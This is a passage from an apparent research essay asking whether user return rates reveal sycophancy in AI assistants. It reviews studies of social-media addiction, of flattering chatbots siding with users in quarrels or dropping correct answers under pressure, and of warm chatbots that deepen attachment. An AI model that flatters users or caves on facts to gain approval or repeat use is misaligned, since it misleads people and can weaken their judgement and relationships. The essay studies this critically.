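Asking people what they want introduces its own bias. The researchers built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. Each user's pool held only about twenty tweets, and few of them may have expressed polite disagreement. Even so, users had stopped to think about each tweet and still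 favoured the ones that agreed with them. An assistant company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with careful surveys might find the same preference.

### People who use a product more than they want to

If people could simply stop using a product when it no longer served them, their return would be good evidence that it still did. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarizes a 2020 field experiment that tested how far this holds for social media. The paper defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using a product now makes a person use it more later, and a self-control problem, in which people plan to use it less and then fail to.

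The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their Android phones to record time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, they paid a random group of participants $2.50 for every hour the participants cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

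To measure self-control, they let another random group set daily time limits on their own apps. Using the limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% did so. The group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. Someone who expected to stick to their plans would have no reason to pay for it.

The researchers then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people would use social media 31% less on average, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes a day for 13%.

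These figures are for minutes, and a person could overuse an app by staying too long on each visit without visiting too often. But habit affects return directly. Opening an app often this month makes a person more likely to open it next month, whatever they got out of it. Allcott and colleagues point out that habit need not be harmful, because people also form habits around things that are good for them. Because of habit, a rise in return can outlast whatever caused it, so a company that looks only at the later figures can't tell whether people are coming back for the product as it is now.

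The researchers recruited volunteers through Facebook ads in the first year of the pandemic, and the surveys guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. When they reweighted the sample to match the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose.

People can overuse social media and still be better off than they would be without it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, based on what people would have to be paid to give it up. By that measure, most users gain overall, though they would gain more by using it less.

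However, people paid to quit social media for a while in experiments felt slightly better. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large randomized experiments from before the 2020 US election. Some people deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and a control group did so for only the first week. A combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.041 among people who left Instagram. An earlier four-week Facebook deactivation improved a broader well-being score by 0.09 standard deviations. Paying people to cut back in the digital-addiction experiment had an effect of the same size, mostly because they could concentrate better.

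Facebook and Instagram have some of the highest return rates of any product ever made, yet the average person who stopped using them felt slightly better. Whether the platforms benefit their users depends on the standard, since the same people would have wanted a good deal of money to stay away longer. Some of that money would have compensated them for missing what everyone else was doing. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song cite research by Bursztyn and colleagues on this trap, in which people stay on a platform because others do, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist.

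*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternative rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) feeds with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Participants were free to keep using the platforms. A control group saw the platforms' own rankings, while a browser extension rearranged everyone else's feeds using one of five alternatives, which did things like promoting constructive posts, demoting toxic ones, or adding news from reliable sources.

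Taken together, the alternatives reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People's reported experiences on social media worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations, and their general well-being did not detectably change. The worse experiences came mainly from two of the alternatives, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may find such posts unpleasant, or may have missed the posts these replaced.

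The rearranged feeds were slightly helpful by one standard and slightly harmful by another, and use rose on one platform and fell on two, so no single figure for use could have summarized the results. The experiment couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and only 3,739 people completed the last survey, so it could easily have missed a small effect on well-being.

Other tests have had the same difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. When Facebook reworked its feed in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", it surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being compared with a group that had kept the old ranking for six months. Platforms can detect a half-percent change in watch time within weeks, so watch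 time guides most decisions. A survey that finds no effect on well-being is only weak evidence that a change did no harm, particularly if the harm falls on a small group.

### What carries over to assistants

When slower measures exposed a bad change, users could notice the problem. Bad search results, clickbait and pop-up ads irritate people, even if some take months to act on it. Flattery rarely irritates people, so it may be more comparable to the feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' own choices, which people preferred partly because it spared them criticism of their own side.

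For much of what people do with assistants, search is a closer comparison than social media. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula or a repaired piece of code has a task with a definite end. More messages per task can therefore mean that the assistant is doing badly, as more queries per session could for Bing. Bing's reasoning about return should also apply to assistants, with the same drawback that one task can count as several visits. An AI company can count tasks more easily than Bing could, because people tend to tell an assistant in full sentences what they are trying to do.

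Quality signals will be harder to adapt to AI assistants. A recommender system chooses among existing items, so YouTube could label a video as tabloid-style once and demote it for everyone. An assistant writes each answer for one person, and whether the answer is flattery depends on that person's situation. "Your plan is ready to go" may be accurate for one bakery but ruinous for Ruth's. A classifier therefore has to assess the plan as well as the answer.

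Platforms have another quality signal that assistants mostly lack. A 2020 study inside Facebook found that comments that drew reactions from people across the political spectrum tended to be much better than comments popular with only one side. This signal depends on many different people seeing the same comment, whereas only the user being flattered sees an assistant's private answer. An assistant can also tailor flattery more closely than a feed can. A feed can only show praise that somebody has posted, but an assistant can praise the particular poem a user finished ten minutes ago.

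In one respect, return rates may be a better guide for assistants than for social media. People stay on Instagram partly because their friends are there, but few people use an assistant because their friends do. Habit and weak self-control could still bring people back. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggest distinguishing engaging features from addictive ones by asking whether people, choosing in advance, would want to use the product more or less. An assistant company could offer optional time limits and see who uses them. Probably few people would limit their use of a coding tool. If many wanted to limit their late-night conversations, that would suggest they were returning more than they wanted to, which return rates alone can't show.

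Facebook discovered the long-run value of its quality signals because it kept a group of users without them for two years. Assistants change too fast for a company to copy this exactly, since users kept on a two-year-old model would leave because it was outdated. A company could hold back a training method instead of a version. It would train each new model both with and without a reward for user approval, and keep the same randomly chosen users on the models trained without it. This would cost much more than an ordinary A/B test. The company would also need to record how the users were doing, and not only their activity, as Facebook did.

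## Short experiments on flattery and the wish to return

Several teams have given people one session with a flattering or a franker assistant, then asked whether they would use it again. This is quicker than following people for weeks, which researchers would have to do to find out whether flattery brings them back. The results depend heavily on the topic. People who describe a quarrel tend to prefer an assistant that takes their side, while people who ask factual questions can lose trust in one that always agrees.

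### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, combines a survey of 11 AI models with three experiments. In the survey, the models responded to 3,027 requests for personal advice and endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. The survey also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster in this set to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a third set, which included lying and forging a signature.

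The experiments tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. Reddit users had blamed the person in each dilemma, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had supposedly done. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, while the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

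In the third experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants do. The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation, compared with disapproval, on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, style varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Real quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
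|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the quarrel | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, affirmation made people feel about 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the quarrel. It also raised their stated likelihood of returning by 13%. These percentages compare average ratings, so the last one doesn't mean 13% more people would come back. In messages written to the other person, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving response, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

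Neither a warm style nor telling participants that an AI had written the reply detectably changed how much affirmation swayed their judgement. Participants did trust the reply less, and were less inclined to return, when they believed an AI rather than a person had written it. The affirming responses were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, yet participants often described the chatbot that gave them as "objective" or "fair". According to The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026), this apparent objectivity is one of the main reasons people take their personal problems to chatbots.

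The standard of benefit here is willingness to repair a quarrel. That is reasonable for the imagined cases, where many outsiders had agreed on who was at fault, but less certain for the real ones. In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. Some of those participants may have been in the right, and an assistant that persuaded them to apologize would not have helped them. The experiment does show that the chatbot's attitude changed people's opinion of their own conduct, and that they preferred the chatbot that made them think better of it.

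### What the flattering assistant is compared with

Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition. They found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as quiet agreement. The gap in intention to return could therefore mean that people are drawn to agreement, that they avoid an adviser who has just criticized them, or both. A company deciding whether to make an ordinary assistant more flattering needs to know how much of the gap exists because people are drawn to agreement.

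In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini that were given different instructions. The baseline version had no special instructions. An "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully where necessary. A mildly sycophantic version could disagree only very gently, and a strongly sycophantic one had to agree even if that made it less accurate.

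All four versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions, but they differed when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. By the end, the objective version was still correct 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It also scored lower than the baseline on satisfaction (3.76 compared with 4.41) and trust (3.73 compared with 4.26). Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline on any of these ratings.

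Making the assistant franker lowered its score by more than half a point, while making it more flattering produced no detectable gain. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small gain. The baseline was also already agreeable, matching users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on standard tests. If the appeal of flattery levels off like this, a company that selects for approval might not make its assistant much more flattering, but it would reject most attempts to make it franker.

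Another 198 people used the same four versions to improve emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Each person wrote a draft, got feedback at least twice and revised it. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline. Another AI model graded the quality of the finished emails, and the grades did not differ significantly. The task may have been too easy for frank feedback to matter.

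The study measured accuracy on test questions and approval in discussions that had no correct answer, so it doesn't show people choosing worse answers over better ones. It also found no significant difference in how many messages people exchanged with each version, so the people who liked their assistant more didn't talk to it for longer. But this was a paid study with a limit on the number of turns, so participants had less reason than ordinary users to continue.

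*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarizes three experiments on political opinions by Steve Rathje and colleagues. People discussed issues such as gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or GPT-4o without special instructions. For a neutral comparison, a control group talked about owning cats and dogs, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. The validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and people 4.04 points more certain, and people enjoyed talking to it more. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity. In the third experiment, validation changed how extreme people's attitudes were mainly when the chatbot supported it with one-sided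 facts.

### When flattery lowers trust

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) came closer to observing return, because participants could stop using the assistant partway through. In the experiment, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half had standard ChatGPT, and half had a version instructed to agree with whatever they thought. For each question, participants gave an initial answer and then a final one. Between the two, they had to consult the assistant on the first question but could skip it on the other two.

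Of the 50 people given standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 given the version that agreed with users. Reported trust rose among people using standard ChatGPT and fell among those using the agreeing version.

The measure combines returning to the assistant with following its suggestions, so someone who consulted it again but overruled it counted as having lost trust. Following the agreeing version was also easy, since it usually meant sticking with one's first guess. Carro never told half of the participants the correct answers. Of the 16 people in that half who followed the agreeing version throughout, 15 described its answers as unreliable or inaccurate. Their continued use would count as success in return figures, even though they didn't trust the assistant.

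Carro acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated. The study excluded 70 submissions, some because the agreeing version had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. Many participants could tell something was odd, and 38% of those with the agreeing version said they would use language models again under different conditions, such as with ordinary ChatGPT.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and praise separately. They had 224 people talk about self-driving cars for about six minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised the user or kept a neutral tone. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

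| Tone | Presents both sides | Adopts the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

In Sun and Wang's experiment, a chatbot that agreed with everything and praised the user seemed to be trying to please. One that agreed in a neutral tone seemed more sincere than one that gave both sides. Sun and Wang also asked participants whether they intended to keep using the chatbot. Their analysis suggests that agreement strengthened this intention by irritating people less. Praise appeared to strengthen it by making the chatbot feel more like human company, but also to weaken it by making agreement look less authentic. The differences in authenticity are modest, and participants barely noticed the change in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81.

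Many users notice flattery without an experimenter pointing it out. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Some users complained that every answer opened with praise for their question. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, tested it with deliberately bad business ideas, and it supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of Claude or Gemini, or noticed that its position changed with the wording of the question.

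Users who objected to the flattery often wrote instructions asking ChatGPT for criticism. If they then kept using it, their annoyance wouldn't show up in its return rate. Other users wanted the affirmation, particularly people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so we can't infer from them how common either reaction is among all users.

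A group at MIT led by Sinan Aral doubts that the verdict against sycophancy is complete. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment that two of the group's members, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, are running. They distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, a flattering or reassuring tone. A new employee who lacks confidence, for example, might make better use of sound advice if it came with encouragement. The researchers plan to vary the two kinds separately and measure how good people's decisions are, but they have not yet reported results. If a kind tone helps people act on good advice, then some of what seems only to please users also benefits them.

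### What might explain the disagreement

The obvious difference between the studies is the topic. Carro's participants wanted a correct answer, so an assistant that repeated their own guess was no use to them, while someone describing a quarrel may want support as well as advice. But the topic can't explain everything, because Sun and Wang found that agreement could make a chatbot seem more or less authentic even when the topic stayed the same.

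The obviousness of the flattery also seems to matter. Carro's assistant agreed absurdly often, and Sun and Wang's seemed less authentic when it added praise to agreement. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied style, affirmation raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the tone was warm and human-like, although tone had no detectable effect on the intention to return. Naveed and Fain's results fit less well. Their strongly sycophantic assistant gave up almost every correct answer under pressure, yet people rated it about as highly as the baseline. Perhaps it seemed less extreme in a friendly discussion of the four-day week, where few people would have been defending an obvious falsehood.

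I think a third difference, whether users can check the answer, explains more than either of these.

In Carro's experiment, the fall in trust was statistically significant only among participants who learned the correct answers. The Reddit users caught ChatGPT flattering them by testing it on things they already knew. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more likely people were to trust it, even when its information was badly wrong, but tools for checking the information made them more sceptical. Users who ask about a quarrel have no set of correct answers to check the response against, and the assistant has only one side's account.

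If this explanation is right, user retention works best as a check on tasks where a company could also test the answers directly, and worst where the company has few other ways to judge them.

If users return less often only when they notice flattery, a company that selects for return also has a problem, because selection would remove the gushing compliments and leave agreement that looks like honest analysis. Ruth, the baker, might have grown suspicious of an assistant that called her plan inspired, but she would have had less reason to doubt one that calmly listed five facts in favour of a second shop and didn't mention the deposit.

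### Saying one would return, and returning

In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirmation raised the stated likelihood of return more than the rated quality of the response. In the live chat, the increases were 0.61 and 0.46. If we treat stated intention as return and rated quality as approval, the earlier model gives a g of about 1.3, assuming the affirming chatbot was as useful as the other one. If it was less useful, g would be closer to 1 but still above it. In either case, return would not help correct approval.

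That reading takes the answers too literally, because the participants' stated intention to return is closer to a second approval rating than to retention. They rated the chatbot's quality and their likelihood of returning in the same questionnaire, minutes after the conversation, so a good mood or a bruised ego would have affected both. Users decide whether to actually return after they have had time to act on an answer. These participants hadn't yet had time to send an apology, or decide against one, and find out how the other person took it.

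People's actual choices can also differ from their ratings. Michael Inzlicht's *The AI Empathy Paradox* describes four studies, led by Joshua Wenger, in which people chose between receiving an empathetic response from a human or from ChatGPT. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, even though people rated the AI's responses as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. People can also use a product more than they intend to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's participants planned to use social media less and then didn't. An experiment that relies on stated intentions could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much flattery raises return rates.

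Cheng and colleagues also asked only about going back with similar questions, whereas a company's return rate counts visits for any purpose. Suppose that one visit in twenty is about a quarrel, and that flattery does increase those visits by 13%. Total visits would rise by only 0.65%. The effect could be larger if people who came for sympathy got into the habit of using the assistant for everything else, or smaller if they stopped trusting its advice after a friendship ended. One conversation is too short to reveal either, which is why Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a three-week study among the five in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*.

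## Trials lasting weeks that measure both attachment and well-being

A few research teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots for several weeks, long enough for the novelty to wear off and for effects on their lives to appear. The teams measured both attachment and well-being. In the largest of these trials, friendlier versions made people want more AI companionship but did not improve their well-being.

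### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

People usually want to repeat experiences they like, but long-term smokers may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Approval ratings mostly measure liking, while return rates depend more on wanting. Return rates will therefore stay high if users come to like an assistant less but still want to use it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with chatbots. The researchers, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The "relationship-seeking" versions of the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, talked as though they had lives of their own and took a personal interest in the user. Others were formal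 and impersonal.

The researchers didn't create these versions with written instructions, because users can sometimes override those by asking a chatbot to behave differently. They changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers. Using pairs of warm and cold replies, the researchers trained another list of numbers, a steering vector v, to add at one layer:

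new activations = old activations + λ·v

A positive λ makes warm replies more likely and a negative λ makes cold ones more likely. The trial used five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), with about 400 people on each. The trial also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and were invited to a follow-up survey about a month later.

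The warmer settings probably also flattered people more. In automated tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a slightly narrower range of λ.

The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. The differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100, except for the health measures.

| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions |
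|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

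The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank because people tired of them and came to like the cold ones more. To track attachment, the researchers measured separation distress by how sad people felt at the end of the week. This sadness rose over the month for everyone, and faster with warmer versions. People also felt less and less understood, and this decline was faster with warmer versions too.

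Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, using sadness as the measure of wanting. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less, and 23% wanted it more but liked it less. That 23% includes users of all five versions, so it doesn't show how much warmth contributed. A warm version put about one more person in 23 into this group than a cold version did. The difference was one in 11 between warm versions discussing personal matters and cold versions discussing politics. The sorting ignored the size of each change, so even a slight rise in sadness counted as wanting more. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

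To check these self-reports, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, but 44% did it. Users of the warm versions were not significantly more likely on average to say goodbye than users of the cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also did. The behavioural evidence is therefore weaker than the questionnaire evidence.

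The measure of emotional health combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the results make a difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction unlikely. Warm versions lifted people's mood 2.5 points more right after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month.

A company that tested these versions for one session would have overestimated the appeal of warmth. Using ratings from the twentieth session would have cut the warm versions' lead by 62%, though the warm versions would still have won. Asking people whether they wanted more would not have corrected the mistake. In the earlier model, return corrects approval only when g·F is smaller than L, the benefit that users lose by getting the more appealing version. Here L was close to zero, because the warm and cold versions were about equally helpful and equally good for people's health. Return would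 therefore favour the cold versions only if g were negative, meaning that warmth drove people away. Measures of sadness and future intentions both suggest that g was positive.

Kirk and colleagues couldn't observe whether people would have returned without pay, because they paid participants £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week. Of those who started, 91% reached the final week, and dropout did not differ between versions. The question about future companionship also concerned AI in general, so someone who wanted more companionship might have gone to a competitor, or kept using the same assistant for spreadsheets as often as before.

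### Why moderate warmth had the strongest pull

Engagingness, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, the strongest setting, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it. The researchers had checked that the chatbot still wrote coherently at this setting, so they suspect that people disliked the behaviour itself. They compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort many people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that makes a joke is pleasant, but one that reminisces about its childhood may be unsettling.

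A company that tried all five settings would therefore reject the most extreme one and choose λ = 0.5, whether it judged by approval or by the wish to return. That setting had the strongest pull and no detectable benefit to health, so rejecting the most extreme one would not prove that the company's tests work. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking over time. The median 2025 model was about as warm as their own at λ = 0.28.

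### Three weeks of agreement

The warm and cold chatbots differed in many ways besides flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much the chatbot agreed with users while giving every version the same instructions on tone. They assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeing version of GPT-4o, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. A second step removed any validating language from the neutral version's replies, to keep them from favoring the user's side. The experiments on quarrels by Cheng and colleagues lacked this neutral comparison.

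People had twelve conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. They chose from topics in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that the chatbot's agreement could do harm.

The agreeing version scored higher than the neutral one for helpfulness and for making people feel better. As the weeks went on, people felt more understood by it and became almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. That gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

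People in the agreeing group were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend measurably less time with other people. The researchers suggest that the chatbot changed what people compared their friends with. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the agreeing group.

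The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. The agreeing and neutral groups did not differ detectably in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other people understood them. The people without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the trial can't show whether even a neutral chatbot affects the weekly measures.

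Waiting three weeks partly corrected users' ratings in the study by Kirk and colleagues, but it would not have done so here. People may get used to a friendly manner, but an assistant that agrees with them also gives them different advice, and advice about a friendship is hard to check.

The result suggests that retention could also mislead if users come back because the assistant has made other people seem less rewarding to talk to. Ruth, the baker, might return because she has started to find her accountant tiresome.

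In a separate one-session study by the same team, 500 people briefly tried the agreeing, neutral and challenging versions without labels. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeing one, compared with the third expected by chance. They often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. As in the British trial, this preference does not show whether people would return freely. Participants in the three-week trial received a bonus for completing all twelve sessions, and dropout did not differ significantly between versions.

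### Trials that looked for benefit

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, found that people could use a chatbot more than they were asked to and also benefit from it. They studied 486 students at three American colleges, giving some an app called Flourish and putting the rest on a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks how the user is feeling, discusses it briefly and suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone or going for a walk. The researchers asked the students with the app to use it twice a week for six weeks, and these students used it 3.49 days a week on average.

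By the sixth week, students with the Flourish app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings than those without it. Their loneliness also fell faster and their sense of belonging grew. Depression, anxiety and stress did not detectably change. Several of the gains narrowly reached statistical significance, and students on the waiting list knew they didn't have the app, which may have affected their answers. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it.

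Flourish rewards use with badges and streaks, which can bring people back whether or not the app helps them, though the researchers take the extra use as a sign of the app's appeal. The average may also be misleading. The reported standard deviation is 3.46 days, almost the largest possible for numbers between 0 and 7 with that average. If it is correct, most students used the app either nearly every day or hardly at all. Cachia and colleagues didn't report whether the frequent users gained more, which a company would need to know before treating repeated use as a sign of benefit.

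Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found neither benefit nor harm overall. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either playing word games or chatting with Replika, a companion app (a chatbot sold as a friend or partner). The groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or relationships, but a trial of this size could easily miss effects as small as Flourish's. Unlike Replika, Flourish repeatedly prompts its users to do something with other people, which may explain some of the difference in results.

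### Why heavy use doesn't prove harm

Studies that compare heavy users with light ones often give a bleaker picture. The best known is a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 completed the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

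People could go on talking after their five minutes, so the trial recorded some voluntary engagement. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. People who spent more time ended the month lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that socializing clearly fell and dependence clearly rose among the people with the highest usage.

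The researchers randomly assigned the version and the topic but not the time people spent, so the results don't establish that a company should worry when users come back too much. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialized less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more, so some of the difference between heavy and light users existed before the trial.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how participants were doing at the start, but this can't account for events during the month. Suppose a participant's partner moves out in the second week. She becomes lonelier, sees fewer of their shared friends and talks to ChatGPT in the evenings. In the data, she looks like someone whom ChatGPT has made lonely, though it may have helped her through a bad month. One of the outcomes, problematic use, partly measures excessive use, so we would expect it to rise with time spent.

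The correlation between time spent and the change in socializing was also modest, at −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

Comparing the randomly assigned versions should be more reliable, and it doesn't show that the version people used most did the most harm. After adjusting for time spent, users of either voice were less lonely and less dependent than users of text. But if an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking, this adjustment hides that harm. The advantages of voice also shrank among people who used it longest.

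On average, people in the trial became both less lonely and less sociable over the month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible. Most of the 2,539 people recruited didn't finish, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Of these, 1,743 were "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users' answers differed only slightly from those of ordinary users. They were a little more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and a little more upset by changes to its voice or personality. The survey asked about people's views of ChatGPT but not their well-being, so it can't show that power users were worse off.

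In an automated analysis of conversations, even among power users, most rarely showed signs of emotional involvement. A small minority showed them regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. If these people are at risk, a company would learn little about them from its overall return rate.

A longer study has similar limits. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Participants were not assigned or paid to use the app, so the study did observe whether people returned by choice. Of the 439, 108 had stopped, and those who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to have continued. People who remained heavily involved had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with others in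 person. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so the study can't establish whether using the app reduced time with friends or losing touch with friends led people to keep using it.

### Taking the assistant away

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to stop using AI assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

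People who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and had more contact with others in person. Some described asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Their emotional state, general well-being and time spent working did not detectably change.

Zhao and colleagues found that people who reported more daily use of an assistant did not benefit more from stopping, although those who had held an account for longer did. If time spent with an assistant made people lonely, the heaviest users should have gained most. The finding therefore counts against the simplest reading of the MIT and OpenAI results, in which each extra minute does a little more harm. It fits better with the idea that, over time, people stop asking one another for help.

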